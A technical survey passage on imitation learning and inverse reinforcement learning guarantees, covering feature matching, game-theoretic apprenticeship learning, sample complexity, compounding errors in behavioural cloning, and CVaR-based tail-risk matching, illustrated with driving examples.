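### Matching feature totals

Suppose the cost of a state is a weighted sum of k features, w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s). The features are known quantities between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right lane or touching another car. The weights are unknown. Let Fᵢ(π) be the expected discounted total of feature i over a run of policy π. The learner's average cost then exceeds the expert's by

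Σᵢ wᵢ (Fᵢ(learner) − Fᵢ(expert)).

Abbeel and Ng use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that this sum is at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the two lists of totals. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most one, the vector's length is also at most one. So a learner whose totals lie within distance ε of the expert's has an average cost within ε of the expert's, for any such weights.

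Brown and Niekum derive a tighter bound from the worst case described earlier, where one feature has all the weight. Each term of the sum is at most |wᵢ| times the largest difference on any feature, so the sum is at most that difference.

If the expert's feature totals are (2, 1, 0.5) and the learner's are (2.2, 0.9, 0.5), the differences are 0.2, −0.1 and 0. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the learner's excess cost is √(0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.224. The true worst case is 0.2, which occurs when all the weight is on the first feature. With equal weights the excess is only 0.033, and with weights (0.2, 0.8, 0) the learner's cost is 0.04 lower than the expert's. Both bounds ignore which actions the expert chose in which state, so the demonstrations may make the worst-case weights very unlikely.

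To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between two steps. They look for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then compute the best policy for those weights. Once the margin falls below ε, they blend the policies to bring the totals as close as possible to the expert's. Each run of the blend follows a single policy, chosen at random at the start.

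Matching an expert's behavior copies the expert's faults along with the skills. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of driving in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. In that style, the expert averaged 0.117 on the collision feature, and the learned policy averaged 0.133.

### Beating the expert when the signs are known

We often know whether a feature raises or lowers the cost, even if we can't say by how much. For example, more collisions mean a higher cost. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), use this knowledge to guarantee a limit on how much worse than the expert the learner can do, without limiting how much better it can do.

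We define each feature so that more of it costs more. The feature weights in the cost are then non-negative, and we can scale them to sum to one. The learner picks a policy, an opponent picks the weights, and the opponent's payoff is the learner's average cost minus the expert's. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature with the largest difference Fᵢ(learner) − Fᵢ(expert), so the learner minimizes that largest difference.

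This smallest achievable value is never above zero. The minimax theorem again lets us swap the order of the players, so suppose the opponent commits to the weights first. The learner then faces an ordinary problem with a known cost and can choose the best policy for it, which costs no more than the expert's. So if −v is the value of the game, v is at least zero, and with enough data and computation

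average cost of learner ≤ average cost of expert − v + ε.

The guaranteed saving v is positive only if some policy, or blend of policies, beats the expert on every feature. For example, if the expert's totals are (2, 1, 0.5) and the learner's are (1.8, 0.7, 0.4), the learner saves at least 0.1 under every allowed weighting. If the expert is perfect on even one feature, v is zero. This happens behind the lorry, where the expert never scrapes. Overtaking is worse on that feature, so the learner should follow too.

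If we don't know the signs, we can also include the negative of every feature. But a class that contains the negative of each of its costs leaves no room to improve on the expert, so v is zero and the learner goes back to mimicking them.

To solve the game, the algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then multiplies the weights to give more emphasis to the features on which that policy compares badly with the expert, and repeats. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's method. The result is again a random choice among all the policies found. At least one of these policies satisfies the guarantee by itself, but which one depends on the unknown weights.

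Syed and Schapire tested both methods in a car simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions a second. Matching reproduced that rate, while the game-based learner drove just as fast but had 0.5. The theorem did not guarantee this improvement, because no policy could drive faster than this expert or leave the road less. A second expert drove slowly, hit cars on purpose and kept leaving the road. Matching copied all of this behavior, while the game-based learner drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. It got the same results without demonstrations, so the improvement came from the signs of the features, not from the expert.

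### Judging the learner by its worst case

In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) use the expert only to narrow down the cost. They keep every cost function under which the expert is within ε of the best policy, then choose the policy with the lowest average cost in the worst case over those functions. They call it the maxmin policy because they work with rewards rather than costs.

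Their example has two routes and two candidate reward functions. Subtracting the rewards from 100 gives these costs:

| Route | First cost function | Second cost function | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (the expert's) | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Bottom | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With ε = 25, both cost functions fit, because the expert is at most 20 worse than the best route. A learner that must do no worse than the expert under either cost function has to take the top route. The maxmin learner takes the bottom route and does 10 worse than the expert if the first cost function is the true one. Maxmin therefore guarantees that the learner's worst case is no higher than the expert's, but not that the learner is no riskier than the expert.

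The maxmin choice also depends on each cost function's zero point. Subtracting 30 from the second cost function on both routes changes nobody's preference between them, but the worst case becomes 0 for the top route and 10 for the bottom, so the maxmin learner switches to the top. Comparing the learner's cost with the expert's avoids this problem because the constant cancels.

### How many demonstrations the totals need

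So far the learner has known the expert's totals exactly. In practice it averages them over n recorded runs. Abbeel and Ng show that

n ≥ 2k log(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

runs are enough to keep the average cost within ε of the expert's with probability at least 1 − δ. Take 15 features, γ = 0.9 (so that each total can reach 10), ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The formula asks for about 77,000 runs. Syed and Schapire bound the error on each feature separately, which brings the number down to about 46,000 and makes it grow only with log k.

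The driving experiment used a single two-minute run for each style. In a second experiment, on a large grid with scattered rewards, Abbeel and Ng needed only a few trajectories to come close to the expert. The formula must hold for every environment with k features, so an easy one may need far less data.

A learner that matches the expert's recorded behavior can still do much worse than the expert when the sample is small. A driver who scrapes the car on one trip in a hundred has about a 10% chance of scraping it at least once in ten recorded trips. If a scrape is recorded, the recorded rate is at least 0.1, and a learner that matches it scrapes at least ten times as often as the driver. At a cost of 15 per scrape, that adds at least 1.35 to the average cost per trip.

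### Copying actions over long runs

Behavioural cloning needs no features, and its guarantees hold for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, but its loss can grow much faster than the length of the run. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step, and a single mistake takes it to states the expert never visited, where every step from the mistake onward costs 1. The expected loss is 0.055 for a run of 10 steps and 4.9 for a run of 100 steps, which is about ninety times as much for a run ten times as long. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the losses would be 0.01 and 0.1.

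In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that this quadratic growth is unavoidable in some environments. Their setting has S states, runs of T steps, and a policy that may follow a different rule at every step. With n demonstrations, the expert visits states missing from the demonstrations with a frequency of order S/n per step. The learner has to guess in those states, and in the worst environment every wrong guess leads to a trap.

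Letting the learner ask the expert questions during practice does not help in that environment. Until the learner takes a wrong action, it sees only what a demonstration would have shown, and afterward it is in the trap, where the expert's answers are useless.

A learner that knows the environment's transition probabilities can do better. Rajaraman and colleagues split the demonstrations in half and copy the expert exactly at every state in the first half. For runs that leave those states, the method computes how often each candidate policy would visit each state-action pair, and chooses the policy whose frequencies are closest to those in the second half. Matching frequencies ordinarily gives an error of order 1/√n, but here only a small share of the runs needs matching, and that share shrinks as n grows, so the excess falls to order S·T^1.5/n. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding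 Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) showed that the exponent 1.5 cannot be improved and that the method runs efficiently.

| What the learner has (deterministic expert) | Excess cost achieved | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | S·T²/n | S·T²/n |
| Questions to the expert during n runs | S·T²/n | S·T²/n |
| Demonstrations and an exact model | S·T^1.5/n | T^1.5/n |

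All entries leave out constant factors. With 50 states and 100 steps, limiting the excess cost to 1 out of a possible 100 takes on the order of 500,000 demonstrations without a model and 50,000 with one.

Most real policies apply the same rule at every step, and this changes the result a good deal. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which selects the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. They assume realizability: the learner searches a finite class of |Π| policies that includes the expert's. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ

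excess ≤ 8 C_max log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where total cost lies between 0 and C_max. The length of the run does not appear in the formula.

The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose the learner and the expert start in the same state and share the same random draws. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement, so a disagreement is equally likely under either policy. The learner's excess cost is at most C_max times that probability. Choosing the maximum-likelihood policy amounts to estimating the distribution of the expert's whole trajectories, and by standard results the probability of a disagreement is then of order log|Π|/n.

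With one rule for all steps, log|Π| is S log A, where A is the number of actions. With a separate rule for each step, it is T times larger. If each step can cost up to 1, C_max is T, so the excess grows with T for a single rule and with T² for separate rules, in agreement with the earlier lower bound. With a million candidate policies, C_max = 100 and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee an excess of at most 1.

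Foster and colleagues also show that linear growth is the best possible without further assumptions, even with only two states and two actions and a learner that can question the expert. Asking the expert helps when the policy has a separate rule for each step and mistakes are easy to repair. If the expert could take over after any single wrong action and add at most μ to the total cost, then μ replaces C_max in the bound, up to logarithmic factors.

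In their 2024 experiments, the researchers rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's total constant, and the excess on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game then did not grow noticeably with the length of the run. The excess did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex policy. The learner's network always had the same architecture as the expert's, so realizability held by construction.

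### Experts who vary their actions

Deterministic experts are easier to match than experts who randomize. For the two-action expert from the previous section, who randomizes, 100 observed choices left a standard error of 4 percentage points in the estimated action frequencies. If the second action costs 1 more than the first, a typical learner's average cost is about 0.04 above or below the expert's, and halving this error takes four times the data.

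For such experts, the main term in Foster and colleagues' bound is of order √(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices change the expected total cost. For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero and the bound returns to the faster 1/n rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the slower rate in general.

Two results that seem to contradict this are consistent with it. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a bound of order S·T² log(n)/n for experts who vary their actions, but they average the excess over all the datasets the learner might have received. Datasets where the learner does better than the expert therefore offset those where it does worse, and in the two-action case the average is exactly zero. The 0.04 matters more to anyone about to deploy one particular policy. The 1/n rate from 2026 in the previous section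 is for a KL divergence. Differences in average cost can be on the order of the square root of that divergence, which again gives 1/√n.

### Adding a learned model of the environment

A learner that can neither practise in the environment nor look up its transition probabilities can estimate them from data and plan in the estimated model. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the resulting difference in average cost by

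ε_π/(1 − γ) + γ(K + 1) c_max √(2ε_P) / (1 − γ)².

The policy error ε_π is the average of −log π(a|s) over the expert's state-action pairs, where π is the learner's policy. The model error ε_P is the average KL divergence between the true and estimated next-state probabilities over the same pairs. The number c_max is the largest absolute cost of a step plus the logarithm of the number of actions. The learner may visit any state-action pair at most K times as often as the expert does.

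The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the run. Doubling it doubles the first term and roughly quadruples the second, because a wrong prediction at one step distorts the estimate of all later costs, and predictions can be wrong at every step. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, K = 2 and a model error of only 0.0001, the second term is about 420. The bound is then useless, since the costs of two policies can't differ by more than 200. With γ = 0.9 instead, the term is 3.8 and the largest possible difference is 20.

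The bound has three further weaknesses:

- K has to be finite. The lorry driver never overtakes, so for a learner that sometimes does, K is infinite and there is no bound. The demonstrations contain nothing from which to learn what overtaking leads to.
- The policy error is not zero for a perfect copy of an expert who varies. For the 80% expert it is 0.50 per step, which makes the first term 50 at γ = 0.99.
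- The proof compares the two policies under the inferred cost function, which may be far from the true one.

The theorem is therefore most useful as a warning about model errors over long runs. Wei and colleagues address this by estimating the cost and the model together, in a way that makes the model pessimistic where data are missing. In 2023 tests with ten expert trajectories and a larger set of other recorded transitions, their two algorithms beat earlier methods in six of nine combinations of robot and dataset.

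Syed and Schapire sketch a stricter kind of pessimism, in which the model sends every state-action pair that the expert tried too rarely to a "dead state". Their comparison with the expert still holds, up to a small error, but the number of demonstrations required grows with the cube of the number of states.

### When the features or the policy class fall short

The feature-based guarantees assume that the features include everything that matters to the cost. If the true cost of a state differs from a weighted sum of the features by at most ρ everywhere, the learner's excess cost over the expert can grow by up to 2ρ/(1 − γ), half from the error in the learner's total cost and half from the error in the expert's. Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, which is accurate when ρ is small, but ρ is large if the features leave out something as costly as a collision.

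Suppose the feature list in the lorry example contains only delays, and a scrape has a true cost of 40. A learner that has to match the expert's one delay per trip must follow the lorry, so it never scrapes. The game-based learner treats delays as bad and always overtakes to have fewer of them than the expert. Its average cost is 2, compared with the expert's 1. Omitting a feature is more dangerous when the learner is free to improve on the expert, because imitation preserves some things that the list omits.

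Behavioural cloning depends on realizability instead. If a driver reacts to an indicator light that the learner's camera can't resolve, no policy in the learner's class agrees with the driver everywhere. Suppose the best available policy disagrees on a fraction η of steps. For cloning that minimises the number of errors, Foster and colleagues bound the excess cost by a constant times C_max·T·(log(|Π|/δ)/n + η), and show that this bound is tight in general. With 100 steps, C_max = 100 and η = 0.001, the term C_max·T·η is 10, and more data won't reduce it.

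They remove the factor T by measuring the mismatch over whole trajectories instead of single steps. But this measure is stricter. A policy that disagrees with the expert on one step in a thousand disagrees somewhere in about 10% of 100-step runs, so the mismatch itself now includes part of the factor.

Asking the expert questions can help here. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first choice is very hard to imitate, but the second step can repair any mistake. A learner restricted to demonstrations has to learn the first choice, which takes more data the more complex that choice is. If it can ask the expert questions, it only has to learn the repair, which takes a handful of runs. They admit the example is somewhat contrived.

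### When the surroundings change

The comparisons with the expert also assume that the learner acts in the same environment as the expert. Suppose a learner copies a driver who always overtakes on a dry road, then drives in the rain from the earlier example, where overtaking costs 3 on average. The driver might have stayed behind the lorry in the rain, at a cost of 1, but demonstrations on a dry road cannot confirm that.

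The maxmin approach allows for a change of surroundings if the features and their weights stay the same. Huang and colleagues recorded an expert on a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, then computed a policy for a 50 × 50 grid with a fifth type. The demonstrations did not limit the weight of the new terrain, so in the worst case it is as costly as the class allows. The maxmin policy avoided it entirely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert. A comparison policy that assigned the new terrain a random weight crossed it.

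This caution can keep the learner away from areas it could use. In a second experiment, the learner balanced a pole on a moving cart, with an unfamiliar block on each side of the track. The first expert had seen only the left block and kept away from it, and a learner trained on that expert alone avoided both blocks. After Huang and colleagues added a second expert, who moved freely past the right block, the learner used that side of the track as well.

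## Can a policy match the expert's average cost and still have a worse tail?

In a two-step task, the agent picks one of two actions at each step, one with cost 0 and the other with cost 1. The expert flips a coin to choose the first action and takes the other action at the second step, so every run has a total cost of 1.

A memoryless policy chooses each action using only the current state and time step, so in this example its second action can't depend on its first. The only memoryless policy with the expert's occupancy measure flips a new coin at each step. Its total cost is 0 in a quarter of runs, 1 in half of them and 2 in the remaining quarter. The average is 1, the same as the expert's, and because the occupancy measures are identical, the averages agree under every other cost function too. But each run in the learner's worst quarter costs 2, while the expert's cost never exceeds 1,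 so the learner's CVaR at level 0.25 is twice the expert's.

### Experts with a memory

Another memoryless policy, which always takes the costly action first and the free one second, would also cost exactly 1 on every run under this cost function. But its occupancy measure differs from the expert's, so it can do worse under a different cost function. If the costly action cost 2 at the first step, this policy would average 2 and the expert 1.5.

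Lazzati and Metelli, in their work on return distribution matching, give a version of the example in which no memoryless policy can match the expert's distribution of total cost. Chance decides whether the first step costs 0 or 1, and the expert then picks the opposite cost at the second step, so its total is always 1. They compare distributions of total cost by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Every memoryless policy is at distance 0.5 from the expert, however often it picks the costly action.

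However, measuring distance from the expert counts improvements as errors. For example, a memoryless learner that always picks the zero-cost action has a total cost of 0 or 1, which is never more than the expert's, so it is no riskier than the expert even though it fails to match it.

In other tasks, a memoryless learner can't do even that. Suppose a driver passes roadworks, which cost 0 or 10 with equal probability, and then gets stuck behind a lorry. Following it costs 3, while overtaking costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise. The expert overtakes only if the roadworks cost 0. The learner sees the lorry but doesn't remember the roadworks.

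| Behaviour behind the lorry | Average cost | CVaR at level 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7 | 13 |
| Always follow | 8 | 13 |
| Flip a coin | 7 | 16.5 |
| Always overtake | 6 | 20 |

A memoryless learner has to overtake at least half the time to keep its average cost down to 7, but any overtaking raises its CVaR above 13. So every memoryless policy has a higher average cost than the expert, a higher CVaR, or both.

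Minimising CVaR often requires this kind of memory, because the harm from another loss depends on how much the run has already cost. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the same is true of Lacotte and colleagues' problem of minimising average cost while keeping CVaR at or below the expert's. Lacotte and colleagues' algorithm, covered in the next section, searches only memoryless policies. This limitation matters in practice because human experts often remember things that the recorded state omits.

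### When the expert is memoryless too

If the expert and the learner are both memoryless, matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly also matches the tail. The learner must then act as the expert does in every state the expert visits, so its total cost has the same distribution as the expert's under every cost function. If the expert's policy changes over time, the occupancy measures must match at each time step, not only in total. Under these conditions, any gap in the tail comes from approximation error.

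A policy can nearly match the expert's average cost and still have a much worse tail. Suppose the expert always takes an action with zero cost, and the learner does the same except in 5% of runs, when it takes an action with cost 1. Their average costs differ by only 0.05, but at level 0.05 the learner's CVaR is 1 and the expert's is 0, a gap 20 times as large as the gap in averages.

Lacotte and colleagues prove that when a learner's occupancy measure is within Wasserstein distance δ of the expert's, its CVaR can still exceed the expert's by at least δ/α in the worst case. The worst case is taken over all environments, all such learners, and all cost functions that vary no faster than the distance between state-action pairs. The bound is 20δ at α = 0.05 and 100δ at α = 0.01.

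The proof defines the distance between two trajectories as the discounted sum of the distances between their steps. The total costs of two trajectories then differ by at most the distance between them. So if the learner's and the expert's distributions over trajectories are within δ, their average costs differ by at most δ under every allowed cost function, and their occupancy measures are therefore also within δ. This makes learners with similar trajectories a subset of learners with similar occupancy measures. A theorem by Pichler shows that the gap in tail risk can reach δ/α for the subset, so the worst case over the larger group is at least as bad.

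The theorem gives a lower bound on the worst case, and the true worst case can be far larger, even for a memoryless expert. Suppose a car starts in the left or right lane with equal probability, and each of two steps costs 1 in the right lane and 0 in the left. The expert always turns the wheel slightly, which changes its lane, so every run costs 1. The learner always holds the wheel straight and stays in its lane, so its runs cost 0 or 2. At each step, the expert and learner are each equally likely to be in either lane, and their actions differ only by the small turn. If that turn counts as a distance of 0.01, the occupancy measures are within 0.02 of each other. At α = 0.5, δ/α is 0.04, but the learner's CVaR is 2 and the expert's is 1, a gap of 1.

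### From the total cost to the tail

Keeping the learner's distribution of total cost close to the expert's limits the gap in the tail. If the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most ε, their CVaRs at level α differ by at most ε/α.

This follows from the definition of CVaR as an average of VaRs. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions of total cost equals the gap between their VaRs, ignoring its sign, averaged over all levels from 0 to 1:

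ε = ∫₀¹ |VaR_L(u) − VaR_E(u)| du,

where L stands for the learner and E for the expert. The CVaR gap uses only the levels from 0 to α and divides by α, so

|CVaR_L(α) − CVaR_E(α)| ≤ (1/α) ∫₀^α |VaR_L(u) − VaR_E(u)| du ≤ ε/α.

The bound is exact when the whole difference lies in the worst fraction α of runs, as it does for the learner that has a cost of 1 in 5% of runs. In the coin example, the distance is 0.5 and the bound at level 0.25 is 2, but the actual gap is 1, because half of the distance comes from runs where the learner's cost is lower than the expert's.

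The same distance also limits the difference in averages to ε, and Lazzati and Metelli show that the variances differ by at most 4ε times the largest possible total cost. The distance does not similarly limit the difference in VaR at a single level. If an expert has a 4.9% chance of losing 15 and a learner has a 5.1% chance, the distance is 0.03. At level 0.05, the expert's VaR is 0 and the learner's is 15, while their CVaRs are 14.7 and 15.

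### Remembering the cost so far

Lazzati and Metelli therefore propose to match the whole distribution of total cost. In their main setting the learner knows the cost function, so it skips the hardest part of inverse reinforcement learning. If it also knows the environment, it can compute the policy with the lowest average cost or the lowest CVaR without any demonstrations. The demonstrations add information about the expert's attitude to risk, such as how much extra average cost the expert will accept for a thinner tail.

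The learner only needs to know the current state, the time step and the cost so far, not the full history. For each combination, it copies how often the expert takes each action. In the coin example, it learns to pick the zero-cost action after a cost of 1 and the costly action after a cost of 0, which reproduces the expert exactly.

The proof that this works for every expert goes through the run step by step. The learner and the expert start in the same situation. If they have the same joint distribution of state and cost so far at one step, copying the expert's action frequencies for each combination of state and cost so far gives them the same joint distribution at the next step. By the last step, their total costs have the same distribution. The policy also has the expert's occupancy measure, so its average cost matches the expert's under every other cost function too.

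If every run has a different total, however, remembering the cost so far amounts to remembering the whole run. To avoid this, Lazzati and Metelli round the cost of each step to a multiple of θ. For a run of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, there are then at most about T/θ possible running totals. Rounding changes each total by at most Tθ/2. Since both the learner's and the expert's totals are rounded, the resulting Wasserstein distance is at most Tθ. With 5 steps and θ = 0.05, there are about 100 possible running totals and the distance is at most 0.25.

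They turn this idea into two algorithms. RS-BC is behavioural cloning with the rounded cost so far added to the state. It counts how often the expert took each action in each combination of state and rounded cost, and chooses an action at random in combinations that never appear in the records. It doesn't need the cost function if the records include the cost of each step and the learner can see its own costs as it acts.

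RS-KT requires the environment's transition probabilities. It uses the demonstrations to estimate the expert's distribution of total cost. It then solves a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) to find the policy whose cost distribution is closest to that estimate.

RS-KT uses only total costs, so if arriving late and scraping another car both cost 15, the learner may replace some of the expert's late arrivals with scrapes. That is harmless if the costs are right, but if a scrape really costs 40, the learner's tail can be much worse than the expert's. Wrong costs affect RS-BC less because it copies what the expert does in each situation.

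### How many demonstrations this takes

With S states, A actions, runs of T steps and a permitted failure probability p, these numbers of demonstrations are enough to bring the learner within Wasserstein distance ε of the expert, up to constants and some logarithmic factors:

| Method | What the learner knows | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | Cost | S·T⁶·(A + log(1/p))·log(1/p)/ε³ |
| RS-KT | Cost and environment | T²·log(1/p)/ε² |

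The number of demonstrations RS-KT needs does not depend on the number of states or actions, because they are needed only to estimate the distribution of the total cost. The steps of the proof give 8T² log(2/p)/ε², although the last line of the published proof has 2 instead of 8, apparently an arithmetic slip. To get within a tenth of the largest possible total with 95% confidence, RS-KT needs about 3,000 demonstrations, whatever the length of the run.

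A guarantee about the tail requires many more demonstrations. The distance between the distributions has to be 20 times smaller to limit the CVaR gap at level 0.05 to the same tenth. By these formulas, that takes 400 times as many demonstrations for RS-KT, about 1.2 million, and at least 8,000 times as many for RS-BC.

The bound for RS-BC is very loose. With 2 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.5, the explicit formula gives roughly 300 billion demonstrations, but 20 were enough on average in simulations of that size. Lazzati and Metelli prove no matching lower bounds, so the number actually needed is unknown.

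They chose the Wasserstein distance because a stricter measure, such as the total variation distance, would make the problem intractable. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Lazzati and Metelli construct a task with S states and T steps in which every algorithm, even one that knows the cost and the environment, still has an expected total variation distance of at least 1/(2e), about 0.18, after (S − 1)^(T−1) − 1 demonstrations. With 11 states and 10 steps, that is just under a billion demonstrations.

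In this task, the expert's last action depends on the whole sequence of states before it, and all sequences are equally likely. If there are about as many demonstrations as sequences, each sequence has about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of never being demonstrated. The learner then has to guess the last action, and with two actions it guesses wrong half the time. The cost function gives each combination of state, action and time step its own decimal place, so every trajectory has a different total cost and every wrong guess changes it. If the learner's total is 1.0002 and the expert's would be 1.0001, the two are completely different under total variation but only 0.0001 apart under the Wasserstein distance, which hardly matters for the tail.

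### What the simulations found

Lazzati and Metelli generated 50 random problems with 2 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, and compared their algorithms with plain behavioural cloning and MIMIC-MD, which both produce memoryless policies. MIMIC-MD, by Rajaraman and colleagues, combines cloning with a known model of the environment. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance to the expert's distribution of total cost, with θ = 0.05.

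| Method | Expert with memory, 20 runs | Expert with memory, 10,000 runs | Memoryless expert, 20 runs | Memoryless expert, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.005 | 0.102 | 0.004 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.011 | 0.118 | 0.010 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.068 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

When the expert has a memory, extra data soon stops helping the two memoryless methods. Cloning's error is 0.072 after 300 demonstrations and falls only to 0.068 after 10,000. RS-BC keeps improving and ends with an error about fourteen times smaller. The standard deviation of cloning's error is 0.058, so memory matters little in some of the random problems and a great deal in others.

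Plain cloning does best when the expert is memoryless, and it doesn't need to know the cost. It has fewer situations to learn because it doesn't split each state by the cost accumulated so far, and it loses nothing by ignoring information that the expert doesn't use.

For a deterministic expert, the argument by Foster and colleagues from the previous section also gives a tail guarantee for cloning. Suppose the learner's run departs from the expert's with probability q, and total cost lies between 0 and C_max. The two distributions of total cost are within C_max·q of each other, so their CVaRs at level α differ by at most C_max·q/α. This holds for every cost function that keeps total cost in that range. With C_max = 100 and q = 0.001, the average costs differ by at most 0.1 and the CVaRs at level 0.05 by at most 2.

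Coarse rounding can cancel out the benefit of memory. When θ = 0.5 and the expert has memory, RS-BC's error after 10,000 demonstrations rose to 0.022, still well below cloning's, but RS-KT's rose to 0.106, above cloning's.

The number of states matters too. In problems with 300 states and 5 actions, RS-BC still had an error of 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations, hardly better than cloning's 0.174. Solving the linear program for RS-KT would have taken too long, so Lazzati and Metelli measured only the error in its estimate of the expert's distribution, which was 0.008. Apart from rounding, RS-KT's own error can be at most twice that. All of these problems were artificial. The errors are also distances between whole distributions, so they don't directly show how much the tails improved.

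### When the cost is unknown

A learner that doesn't know the cost function can't track the cost so far, but if it has a short list of candidates, it can keep a running total for each. Lazzati and Metelli show that RS-KT then needs only slightly more data, because the number of demonstrations grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Memory is the main limit, since with 100 possible running totals per candidate, three candidates already give a million combinations for each state and time step.

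For a completely unknown cost between 0 and 1 per step, they prove that on the order of S·A·T³·log(1/p)/ε² demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's distribution of total cost to within ε under every cost function at once. A policy that matches all of these estimates as closely as possible would have a cost distribution within 2ε of the expert's, whatever the true cost. Its CVaR at any level α would exceed the expert's by at most 2ε/α.

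This would be a very strong guarantee, but so far it is only statistical. The theorem shows that the demonstrations contain enough information to find the policy, but it assumes that the learner knows the environment and has an oracle. This oracle is a hypothetical procedure that finds the best policy among all those that can depend on the whole history. Each policy is judged by the cost function that is worst for it. Lazzati and Metelli leave open whether any efficient algorithm can do this, even approximately.

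*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) offers a practical algorithm for an unknown reward, with a different aim. It treats the reward for each state and action as random and infers its distribution. The algorithm searches for rewards under which the expert's returns come as close as possible to stochastically dominating the learner's. It also trains a policy to do well on a chosen risk measure, which is CVaR at level 0.05 in the main experiments.

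Dominance in this direction means the expert is no riskier than the learner. Wu and colleagues assume this to fit the rewards, but a safety guarantee would need the learner to be no riskier than the expert. They prove that their algorithm converges after on the order of 1/ε² iterations, where ε is the optimisation accuracy, but convergence alone doesn't limit the learner's risk under the true reward. Their policies also depend only on the current state, so these policies can't reproduce the expert in the coin example.

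## How can the expert's tail risk serve as a limit when the cost is unknown?

If the learner knew the cost, the limit would be easy to write down. It would choose the policy that minimises

E[C_L] subject to CVaR(C_L) ≤ CVaR(C_E),

with both CVaRs at the same level α. The expert's own policy meets this limit, so the best policy within it also has an average no higher than the expert's. A solution is therefore no riskier than the expert in two senses at once.

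The policies that the limit rules out depend on the CVaR level. Behind the lorry, a learner that overtakes on a fraction q of trips has an average cost of 1 − 0.25q and a CVaR at level 0.05 of 1 + 14q. The expert's CVaR is 1, so the learner must always follow to meet the limit. At level 0.75, always overtaking also has a CVaR of 1, so it meets the limit and lowers the average cost by 0.25 per trip. Lacotte and colleagues state that the expert solves the problem of minimising average cost under this limit, which is true here at level 0.05 but not at level 0.75. In general, the expert is only guaranteed to meet the limit.

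### A price on the tail

Their method, risk-sensitive GAIL or RS-GAIL, replaces the limit with a price λ ≥ 0 on excess CVaR:

min over π of max over λ of { E[C_L] − E[C_E] + λ (CVaR(C_L) − CVaR(C_E)) }.

If the learner exceeds the risk limit, the multiplier λ can rise without bound, so the policy that attains the minimum must stay within the limit. For any fixed λ, the learner minimises its average cost plus λ times its CVaR. With CVaR taken at level 0.05, overtaking the lorry on every trip changes this sum by −0.25 + 14λ, so any λ above about 0.018 deters the learner from doing so.

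Since the true cost is unknown, Lacotte and colleagues also take the worst case over all cost functions f in a class. They then move the choice of λ to the front:

max over λ of min over π of max over f of { E[C_L] − E[C_E] + λ (CVaR(C_L) − CVaR(C_E)) },

where f now determines all the costs. For each λ, what remains is a game between a cost and a policy, much like the ordinary one. But the price is now fixed before the learner chooses its policy, and this can change the answer.

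Suppose one route always costs 6, and another costs 20 in a fifth of runs and nothing otherwise. An expert who takes the risky route on one trip in eight has an average cost of 5.75 and a CVaR at level 0.05 of 13. No mixture of the two routes within that CVaR limit has a lower average. Yet with any fixed weight on CVaR below 1/7, the learner does best by taking the risky route on every trip, which gives a CVaR of 20. With any weight above 1/7, it never takes that route, and its average is 6. No fixed weight leads to the expert's policy, even though the cost is known. The reordered problem has a value of 5 instead of 5.75, a difference known as a duality gap.

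With an unknown cost, the gap closes if the learner can copy the expert exactly and the cost class includes a cost of zero everywhere. Copying the expert then scores 0 for every weight on tail risk, and no policy can score lower, whichever player moves first. The gap can return if the learner's policy class excludes the expert's policy or if the objective includes the usual entropy bonus, as RS-GAIL's does.

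### CVaR as an average over reweighted runs

Lacotte and colleagues use a second formula for CVaR to turn this game into a comparison of occupancy measures. Each run gets a weight ζ between 0 and 1/α, and the weights must average 1. CVaR is the highest weighted average cost that such weights can give. For the overtaking learner at level 0.05, the weights can go up to 20, so the 5% of runs with a scrape can carry all the weight. This gives a CVaR of 15, as before.

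The mix has the same form, with weights ξ = (1 + λζ)/(1 + λ). These never fall below 1/(1 + λ), so every run keeps some weight. Each weighting changes how often each state-action pair occurs, and Lacotte and colleagues call the new frequencies a distorted occupancy measure. D(π) is the set of these measures for a policy π, and the mix divided by 1 + λ is the highest average cost over that set. When λ is 0, the set contains only the ordinary occupancy measure and RS-GAIL reduces to GAIL.

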